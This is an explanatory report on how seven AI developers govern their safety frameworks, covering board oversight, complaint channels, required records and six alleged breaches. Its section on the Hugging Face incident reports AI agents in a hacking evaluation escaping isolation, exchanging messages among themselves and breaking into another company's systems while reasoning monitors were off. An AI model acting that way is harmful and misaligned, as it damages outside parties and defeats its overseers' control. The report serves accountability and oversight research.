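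Microsoft's framework is subject to the company's ordinary board oversight. Microsoft said in 2024 that the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees its AI policies. Outsiders therefore know which committee to write to, but the framework does not require the Executive Officers to tell the committee about a high-risk model, even when they approve one over their staff's objections. The governance passage in Amazon's framework mentions no one above senior leadership. Amazon's directors may receive regular briefings, but the company has not committed to them in the framework.

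Directors' willingness to object also depends on who can remove them. If Musk wanted to release a Grok model and SpaceX's other directors overruled him, he could use his majority of the votes to replace them. Mark Zuckerberg has majority voting control at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have it together at Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, but their investors mostly want growth. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only ones of these companies where a body with a safety mission chooses most of the directors, which makes it more frustrating that Anthropic tells its board so late.

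### Who receives a complaint

Even a strong board can't act on a breach it never hears about. Anthropic has the most detailed published reporting rules of the seven companies. Staff can report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. In March 2026, it published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because people often hesitate to make a formal accusation when they are unsure of the rules.

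Anthropic's directors get a quarterly update on all of these reports, including those the company found to be unsubstantiated. The company must also notify them promptly if it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

The quarterly update is the better safeguard, because management cannot keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. But it may arrive three months late. If a safety researcher in the test scenario reported a breach two weeks before the launch, the model might be public for most of a quarter before the directors heard. The prompt notice would be faster, but the board would receive it only if somebody first decided that the complaint was true and serious. That person may be the RSO, who interprets the policy.

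The rule that sends complaints about the RSO to at least one board member has two gaps:

- It does not cover complaints about the CEO, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. The alternative recipient must be independent of the RSO but may well report to the CEO.
- It does not require the board member to be independent. The CEO is a board member, so he could receive a complaint about a decision that he made with the RSO.

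Anthropic could close both gaps by sending any complaint about either officer to a member of the safety and risk committee.

Meta's planned procedure has a more obvious flaw, because the two officers who rate its models will receive every report. Its internal governance function will get copies, which should make reports harder to suppress. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate, but the framework does not require anyone to pass the report to the SSC.

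Channels like these work only if staff recognise that something is wrong. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May 2026 that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". These employees do not seem to have hidden anything, and they had no reason to file a complaint about something they did not consider a breach.

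### Audits and annual reviews

Regular checks can find problems that nobody has reported. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could show that both officers approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board, but not that they were right to approve it.

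In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A procedural reviewer could find the delay by checking dates. The missing techniques matter more for safety, but finding that lapse takes someone who understands the tests.

The LTBT approves the experts who comment on Risk Reports, but management can choose the procedural reviewer without asking the trust. The policy does not specify who receives the annual review, or commit Anthropic to publishing it or sending it to the directors. A critical review could therefore go no further than an executive whose work it criticised. Anthropic should send the full review to the board, the LTBT and management at the same time.

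Microsoft relies on internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules, and they normally report to a board committee instead of the managers whose work they examine. They can also demand records that an outside reviewer might never see. Most of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had not promised anything similar.

An auditor still needs a clear rule to test, so a vague framework gives auditors less to report. At Microsoft, an auditor could check whether an Executive Officer or a delegate approved a high-risk model, but not whether the right delegate did, because the framework sets no limits on delegation. If the decision-maker rejected the safety staff's concerns, nobody has to record why, so the file might not mention those concerns at all.

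### California's channel to the directors

SB 53 sets a legal minimum for internal reporting. A large frontier developer must have a process through which certain employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The Act also forbids retaliation against these employees for raising such concerns with the authorities or with people inside the company who can investigate.

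This is the only rule that gives directors at all the large developers a regular account of safety complaints, whatever their frameworks provide. It also handles complaints about executives better than Meta's planned procedure does, but its protection is only partial. A company need not send the report to the accused executive, yet that executive may still decide the investigator's pay and promotion.

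The channel's protection is also limited to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who runs biological tests should qualify, but a sales manager who sees a customer get early access to an untested model probably would not. Anthropic's own channel is open to all staff.

The process also covers only some breaches. Employees can use it to report a breach of the framework that a company publishes under SB 53, because such a breach violates the Act. If the company has broken a commitment that appears only in a voluntary policy, they may have to show that the breach created a specific and substantial danger. Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate legal and voluntary documents, so an employee at either company would have to work out which one it had breached before knowing whether the law protected the report.

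Quarterly sharing is also too slow for a dispute over a launch two weeks away. A company could add an urgent route, so that whenever its safety staff object in writing to a planned release, the objection reaches a non-executive director before the release. At OpenAI, that director could be Kolter, whose committee can already halt the launch. At Anthropic, it could be Narasimhan or Liddell, who would have to persuade the rest of the board.

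## What must be written down, and who can read it

Directors, auditors and regulators often look into a release only after it has happened, so they depend on what the company wrote down beforehand. A complete file contains the evidence, including the tests, their results and their known weaknesses; the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable; and a record of who approved what, when, and over whose objection.

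In the test scenario, the evidence would include the inconclusive biological test. The rationale might be that the misuse filters would stop an attacker even if the model had crossed the threshold. The decision record would show that the CEO approved the release on a certain date, after the head of safety had asked for more time. Without the decision record, an investigator could judge whether the release was sensible but not who should answer for it.

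### What each framework requires

| Company | Evidence | Rationale | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test results and safeguards for each model in a Risk Report | Risk-benefit determination in the Risk Report | The CEO and RSO share their decision with the board and the LTBT |
| OpenAI | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | The SAG's reasoning; a justification for accepting the risk | The SAG's recommendation; nothing specific for leadership's own decision |
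| Google DeepMind | Capability assessment | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at the higher thresholds | None required |
| Microsoft | Documented evaluations, with their weaknesses | Recommendation making a three-part case | None required |
| Amazon | Report on any result above a threshold; safeguards evaluation report | Plan for reducing the risk | None required |
| xAI | Results of risk assessments | None required | None required |
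| Meta | Test results and shortcomings, in planned public reports | Explanation of deployment decisions, in the same reports | The process for recommending a model, but not necessarily the approver |

Anthropic has the longest list of required contents. For each threat, a Risk Report must analyse in absolute terms the risk that remains after safeguards. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on comparisons with competitors, the report must also cover what Anthropic knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its conclusion, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

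Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This rule is valuable because a favourable comparison with competitors could otherwise hide how dangerous a model is. Each report must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

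Staff comments on a draft go to the CEO and the RSO, and later to the board and the LTBT, so the file should preserve dissent. But nobody has to answer the comments. The authors may also use them to improve the draft, so a director could read criticism of a passage that no longer exists. The authors could solve both problems by noting under each major comment whether they accepted it and why.

OpenAI divides the evidence between two documents. The Capabilities Report gives test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, with evidence that they work. It also assesses the residual risk and notes any important limitations. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, so someone has to check that safeguards tested on an older model still work for a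 more capable one.

OpenAI's legal compliance document requires the company to record why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This is one of the most useful requirements in any of these frameworks. For example, if the justification depends on nobody having a reliable way past the misuse filters and a researcher then publishes one, staff can see at once that they need to reconsider the release.

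OpenAI's records are weakest if leadership overrules the SAG. The company must document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and for major deployments it promises to publish its own reasoning for going ahead. The records could therefore contain the SAG's argument for delay and the company's public argument for release, but no explanation of why the CEO chose release over delay.

Google DeepMind requires a residual risk assessment for a model at either kind of threshold, but a safety case only for a model at a Critical Capability Level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a safety case as an "assessable argument", which is a good standard because a reader can look for the step that fails. If new information materially changes the argument, staff must send the safety case back to the governance function. A safety case records why its authors think the risk is acceptable, but the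 people who approve it do not have to write down their own reasons or any disagreement.

Microsoft has a similar gap. It requires evaluators to document their assumptions, methods, results and doubts, but it does not require the Executive Officers to record their judgment of whether staff made the case for deployment in good faith. Its documentation for customers is more concrete, because it may list tasks essential to a high-risk rating that the model reliably fails to complete, and outsiders can test that claim.

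Amazon's most specific documentation requirements apply only when a model exceeds a threshold. For any frontier model, Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluation in connection with the launch, but does not specify how much. Amazon logs physical access to its cloud data centres and keeps the records for at least ten years, but its framework sets no similar rule for recording who approved a model.

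xAI's framework requires only the results of risk assessments, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes its own contents in much the same way. It covers malicious use and loss of control, tests dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and gives methods and results for each risk. The card dates from April and applies the 2025 version of xAI's framework, so that older text is the one to use when checking whether xAI kept its promises for that model. Meta plans to publish reasons as well as results, and would disclose more than xAI if it does so in detail.

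### What the law adds

The EU Code comes closest to requiring all three kinds of record. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify accepting the systemic risk, identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. OpenAI's wording about conditions evidently comes from this rule. The description of the decision need not name the approver, but a company would struggle to write an honest one without mentioning any serious internal objection.

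Under the Code, signatories must also keep documentation on a model's evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must keep track of key risk management decisions so they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code. A company drafting its own rules can start from METR's example framework, which includes sections on record-keeping, model reports and risk reports for internal use.

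California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also publish a reason for any material change to its framework, but the statute does not expressly require it to explain why it accepted the risk of releasing a model or to say who made that decision.

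Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The public most needs an official to read the records on internal use, because no product launch alerts outsiders that a model is being used.

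California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to OES. The National Law Review advises companies to set up internal escalation procedures because they have only 15 days to report, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. If a company has to work out after an incident who approved the model, it loses much of that time.

### Who can read the records

Anthropic and OpenAI are the most specific about access.

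| Reader | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Risk Report with redactions | For major deployments, test scope, results and reasoning, with redactions or summaries where necessary |
| Staff | Unredacted Risk Report for at least 200 people; a minimally redacted one for all regular-clearance staff | Summary of test results and the SAG's recommendation, on request |
| The board | Risk Report, the officers' decision and staff comments, after approval | "Visibility into processes", plus whatever the SSC requires from leadership |

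Until July 2026, all of Anthropic's regular-clearance staff could read the unredacted report. Version 3.4 limited guaranteed access to 200 people because some information is important to the risk assessment but highly sensitive, and because the company is growing. This is reasonable, and it is difficult to hide a serious problem from 200 colleagues. But the policy does not specify who chooses the 200. Anthropic should include everyone who commented on the draft, since they are the most likely to notice if the final version misrepresents their concerns.

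Employees who have read the full report can also point out when redactions remove information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. They can do this only if they know what the public can see, so Anthropic should give them the two versions side by side.

Companies have good reasons to redact. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its own. It acknowledges each redaction and tries to give a brief reason, though often only in very general terms. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention rule matters most, because a regulator can later compare the two versions.

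None of these reasons would normally justify hiding the approver's job title. Publishing the title would not help anyone build a weapon. Privacy might justify leaving out a junior employee's name, but a chief executive's approval of a major product is not a private matter.

Outside reviewers can partly compensate for redactions in the public version. When Anthropic commissions an external review, it may redact the reviewers' copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers must comment on whether the public redactions are justified and whether any of the redacted material bears on their disagreements with Anthropic. Since version 3.4, Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, provided that at least one reviewer sees each part. This allows specialists, such as biologists, to review the parts in their field, but a reviewer who sees only one part cannot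 judge whether the full report supports its overall conclusion.

Google DeepMind's disclosure rules focus on governments. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the lab aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. That information may include test results and plans for safeguards. The rule covers the emergency in which a government most needs to know, but the lab only aims to share the information, without promising to, and it decides for itself whether the risk is unmitigated.

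### A worked example: Nova Premier

Amazon's public evaluation of Nova Premier is detailed but lacks a decision record. Krishna and colleagues hoped it would be a transparent template for safety audits across organisations, so it is fair to read it as an auditor would.

| Kind of record | What the evaluation contains |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Detailed. It includes the results of 120 prompts on biological weapons and the findings of outside assessors |
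| Rationale | Present. The model is below every threshold, and refusals, filters and monitoring reduce the remaining risk |
| Decision | Missing. It does not identify who approved the release, when, or whether anyone objected |

The evaluation concludes that the model is safe under its "current mitigation stack", meaning the safeguards then in place. An auditor can infer that the conclusion would need to be reviewed if Amazon weakened those safeguards, but it would be better to state that condition outright.

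A short record could supply the missing information. The draft below uses real test results, but the approver, timing, objection and response are invented.

| Entry | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Nova Premier to all customers with its current safeguards |
| Approver | Senior vice president for the model development team, deciding personally |
| Time | 4 p.m., three days before launch |
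| Evidence seen | Results from Nemesys, METR and Amazon's cybersecurity teams |
| Reasons | The model is below all three thresholds, and its answers are too incomplete to let a non-expert reliably build a weapon |
| Objection | The head of biological testing wanted a two-week delay because the model answered 44 questions it should definitely have refused |
| Response | Release on schedule, block those questions before launch, and repeat the test within 30 days |
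| Reconsider if | Tests without safeguards reveal more capability, or users find a reliable way past the filters |
| Sent to | Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and a board committee, the same day |

An executive could complete this in perhaps ten minutes. The public version could omit the technical details and still give the approver's job title, the date and whether anyone objected. Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite would benefit from the same addition.

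### How records go wrong

People can write the reasons for a release after they have decided on it. Amazon published its evaluation of Nova Premier months after the launch. The reasoning may well date from before the launch, but readers cannot tell from the publication date. Someone who already knows that a release went well will also tend to remember the evidence as clearer than it was. The approver should therefore sign and date the reasons before the release, and add later findings as separate entries without editing the original.

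Dissent can also disappear as a document moves up through management. A safety researcher might write that a test is unreliable, a manager might change this to "some uncertainty remains", and the executive might then read that the team is broadly comfortable. OpenAI's rules allow a similar loss because they don't require the SAG's record to show how its members divided. If the chair recommended a release against the wishes of most members, the record could look unanimous. The objectors should write their own entry, or at least approve the summary of their views.

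Some records may not name the approver at all. Public documents often attribute a judgment to the whole company, as Anthropic did when it announced "our determination" that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold. That is normal in a public announcement, but it is a problem in an internal file, because even the board would then have to ask who made the judgment. Anyone who approves under delegated authority should say so when signing and attach the delegation.

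Good records also include facts that embarrass the company. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its testing had left out some techniques. Its internal Capability Report disclosed the same gap, so a reviewer could find it without repeating the tests.

Requiring more paperwork may not make staff more candid, because those who expect a lawyer or journalist to read their words may write less, or argue in conversation and record only the result. A short form with a compulsory entry for objections reduces this problem, because someone would have to write "none" and sign it to leave out a known objection.

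## Alleged breaches, and who answered for them

A breach is a company's failure to do what it promised, whether or not harm follows. Few companies publish their approval records, so outsiders usually learn of a possible breach from an announcement, a journalist or a watchdog group. In the six cases below, Anthropic admitted its lapses, and the dates alone show that xAI missed a deadline. Google and OpenAI each deny an allegation, while Microsoft seems to have confirmed only part of what journalists reported. In the last and most serious case, OpenAI admits that it missed warnings, and critics argue that it also broke its framework.

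### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint procedure for reviewing models two years before Anthropic published the first framework. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the companies set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Together they defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. The review included finding out what the model could do.

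On that description, the board should have reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that this did not happen. Its journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of their account, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without telling users and without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

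Madhyamam attributes the decision to Microsoft without naming an executive. Semafor pointed out in February 2023 that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the test. According to Futurism, test users were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's forum by late November 2022, more than two months before its Western launch. A Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm the earlier testing, which supports the claim that a test took place but not the claim about the board.

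In its 2023 statement, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review. The statement could be true even if The New Yorker is right, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 between the Indian test and the wider launch. But most readers would have assumed the review came before the first public use.

If the reports are accurate, Microsoft broke an internal rule rather than a published framework. The case also shows a weakness of joint boards, because OpenAI could object but Microsoft ran Bing and could go ahead anyway.

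### Anthropic's own list of lapses

Anthropic's first policy committed it to testing its models on a schedule. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), then Sam McCandlish, was responsible for carrying out the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed where it had fallen short in the first year.

The missing techniques were standard ones, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Staff had also been unsure how and where to record changes to "placeholder" evaluations, the provisional tests Anthropic had started with.

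Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It said that staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests, that the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and that the results still showed the models were far enough from the thresholds. This is plausible, but only Anthropic assessed how serious the lapses were.

The company used "we" when it answered for the lapses and did not attribute them to any individual. That hardly matters for a three-day delay. Jared Kaplan became RSO the same month, so he, rather than the officer who had overseen the first year, was responsible for applying its lessons.

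Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance and a more flexible policy. The second conclusion deserves some suspicion, because a company that misses a deadline can reduce future breaches either by meeting the next one or by relaxing the rule.

### xAI's late framework

By the Seoul deadline of February 2025, xAI had published only an eight-page draft of its safety framework. It set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed that xAI missed the May deadline.

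The final text, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, making it 102 days late. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* counts from the Seoul deadline, because the February draft was mostly placeholders, and puts the delay at six months. The longer count seems fairer, since the signatories had promised a framework and the draft was only an outline.

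In the meantime, xAI launched a major model, Grok 4, in July (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Customers got the model before the public could read the company's final framework or its evidence that the model was safe.

The public does not know who at xAI was responsible for finishing the framework, or who decided that Grok 4 could go ahead without it. xAI had not officially explained the missed deadline when AIChief covered it in *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*. This is the easiest of the six breaches to establish, because xAI had promised a specific document by a specific date.

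### Google's late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's promises were less precise. At Seoul, it committed to test models before deployment, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to be open about the process, including any role for governments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety results. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke both the Seoul commitments and earlier promises it had made to the US government in July 2023.

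Google published a model card about a month later. By August, 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter of protest, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they called the card "minimal" and complained that it lacked any substantive detail about outside evaluations.

Google DeepMind's framework, then at version 2.0, did not name the body responsible for approving the release of a model that had reached a threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether that body considered Gemini 2.5 Pro, or who decided to release the model before publishing its model card.

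The lawmakers addressed their letter to Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, but a spokesperson gave the reply that TIME published. The spokesperson said that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the release.

That admission weakens Google's defence but does not quite defeat it. The words "as appropriate" let Google decide when to involve outsiders, and the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing results. Google clearly failed to meet the purpose of the commitments, but it is arguable whether it broke their wording. The lawmakers sensibly asked for a specific timeline for future reports, which would make any further delay as easy to prove as xAI's.

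A similar question arose when Google updated Deep Think, its mode for slower and more careful reasoning, and pointed to the safety evaluation of an earlier model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google replied that it had done additional evaluations confirming that the model was safe to launch.

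### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that was the first it had treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tighter security and safeguards against misuse by customers when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. If the company deploys the model internally on a large scale, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place.

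OpenAI denied any breach. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI argued that the framework requires misalignment safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the requirement in the system card.

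The critics have the better reading of the text. The framework's requirement for misalignment safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the table's next column, which explains the risk. But another passage lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy. This gives OpenAI some support, so Nathan Calvin of Encode went too far in suggesting the text was unambiguous.

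OpenAI's evidence is a bigger problem than its reading of the framework. It acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. In its system card, it described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Although OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason for more safeguards, it used uncertainty about autonomy to justify fewer. To be consistent, it should have applied the misalignment safeguards too, at least if staff were using the model widely.

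The public knows more about who decided in this case than in the earlier ones. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found the safeguards against misuse sufficient, and the spokesperson cited its judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Sam Altman, who makes or delegates the final decision, announced the High rating, but the public does not know whether he approved the release himself.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute returned five months later, when OpenAI's agents worked independently for days.

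### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve their assigned tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

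Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly a day later.

#### What OpenAI had promised

The Preparedness Framework had warned of this kind of danger in its entry on High cybersecurity capability, which says that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. This is partly why the framework requires the misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

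Calvin, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network each argued in some form that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's guideline is to halt development (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Johnston also said that a model had clearly shown long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. In August, it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra had not been involved, but that did not settle the research model's rating.

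The critics' reading is plausible but not certain. Johnston himself noted that the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated. The threshold also describes what one model can do, while the attack came from many agents sharing their discoveries. OpenAI isolated the research model's weights after discovering the attack, so any breach of the duty to halt would mainly concern the weeks before the weights were isolated.

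#### Whether anyone was responsible for the test

No provision of the framework assigned responsibility for running this evaluation safely. Three came close.

| Provision | Who it made responsible | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the framework covers a model | The SAG, in unclear cases | Who had to raise the question before a test |
| Security controls for High models | On-call staff, who monitor systems and respond at all hours | Whether they could stop a test, and when they should |
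| Final decisions under Appendix B | The CEO or a designated person | Who approved an individual test or its safeguards |

The framework treats tests mainly as a source of evidence for later decisions, not as dangerous activities that need separate approval. It calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, because refusals may obscure what the model can do. Running the test with fewer refusals was therefore consistent with the framework.

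OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". His point applies best to the monitoring, because OpenAI could have tested the models well with monitoring in place.

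#### What staff decided

The decision to restart testing in July may have mattered more than the missed warnings in May or the on-call staff's advice on June 27 that the evaluation need not stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, and responders found evidence of a serious compromise the next day. They took the affected system offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7. Agents regained access to the internet on July 8.

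In its technical report, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communications. Its account of the restart does not identify who approved it. It would be unfair to blame the on-call staff, since the framework gave them no rule for deciding when a test had become too dangerous to continue.

#### Who answered

Several people spoke for OpenAI. Greg Brockman, its president, said in July that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened (Fortune, 2026). Eric Wallace, a safety researcher, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer, gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference in August (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson pointed to oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

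Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" in podcast remarks that Forkast reported. Under Appendix B, he is the person most clearly answerable, but that does not show that he knew about the test or approved its safeguards.

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter public account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is an admission of fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise summarised the report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

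#### What followed

OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This suggests that these rights had been unclear. Responders who receive the most severe alerts can now end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI is building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds quickly.

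Outside investigators examined the agents more closely than they examined the people supervising them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They covered June 26 to July 13, a period that began after the warnings in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

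After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had also found evidence of its models breaching real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios. A framework that assigns the release decision but not responsibility for dangerous tests leaves a serious gap.

### What six cases can show

| Case | Status | Who was meant to decide | Who decided, as far as the public knows | Who answered |
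|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft seemed to confirm the test; journalists reported the missing approval | The joint Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft, reportedly without the board | A spokesperson |
| Anthropic's first year, 2023–24 | Admitted | The RSO was responsible for implementation | Unknown | Anthropic, as "we" |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | Clear from the dates | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody when the deadline passed |
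| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Disputed | An unnamed governance body, if the model had reached a threshold | Unknown | A spokesperson |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Disputed | The CEO or a designee, advised by the SAG | The SAG gave its view; the final approver is unknown | A spokesperson |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI admits missing warnings; critics allege a breach of the framework | Nobody specifically; the CEO or a designee for "all final decisions" | On-call staff advised against stopping; whoever approved the restart is unknown | Brockman, Altman, two staff members and a spokesperson |

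Six cases are too few to show which company breaks its promises most often, and these came to light in very different ways. Anthropic's lapses are public because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. OpenAI published a detailed framework, a long system card and a technical report that its critics could use. Amazon and Meta do not appear in the table, but that may be only because their commitments and disclosures give outsiders less to check.

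The cases also involve different kinds of promises. Only Anthropic's first year, GPT-5.3-Codex and Hugging Face concern a company's conduct under a published framework. The Indian test seems to have broken an internal rule, Google's critics relied on international and government pledges, and xAI was late in producing its framework.

In these six cases, outsiders could establish a breach most easily when the promise included a date. Companies had more room to deny a breach when the promise depended on phrases such as "as appropriate" or "large-scale". The public cannot identify the individual who made the decision in any of the six, even where the company had said in advance which person or group should make it.

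## Which laws can be used when a framework is breached

A company that breaks its safety framework may have to answer to regulators, customers or investors. Most of the laws they can use are older than the frameworks and apply only if the breach also misled someone, endangered the public or resulted from serious neglect by the people in charge. California's SB 53 is the main exception because it penalises the breach itself.

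| Route | Who can act | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The company | $1 million per violation | No public penalty |
| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General | The company | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The company | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No public fine |
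| Federal consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company and sometimes its executives | Usually no fine for a first offence; more than $50,000 per violation of an order | Investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property | Companies and individuals | $2,500 per violation, plus repayment | Suit against OpenAI pending |
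| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | The company, directors and officers | No single cap | No known case over a framework |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors and officers | No cap | No known case over a framework |

### SB 53: a penalty for the breach itself

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The state does not have to prove harm or bad intent when a developer breaches its framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation was. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a company that ran a model without a required filter for 30 days might have committed one violation or 30.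 It sets no penalty for the executive who decided to run the model without the filter.

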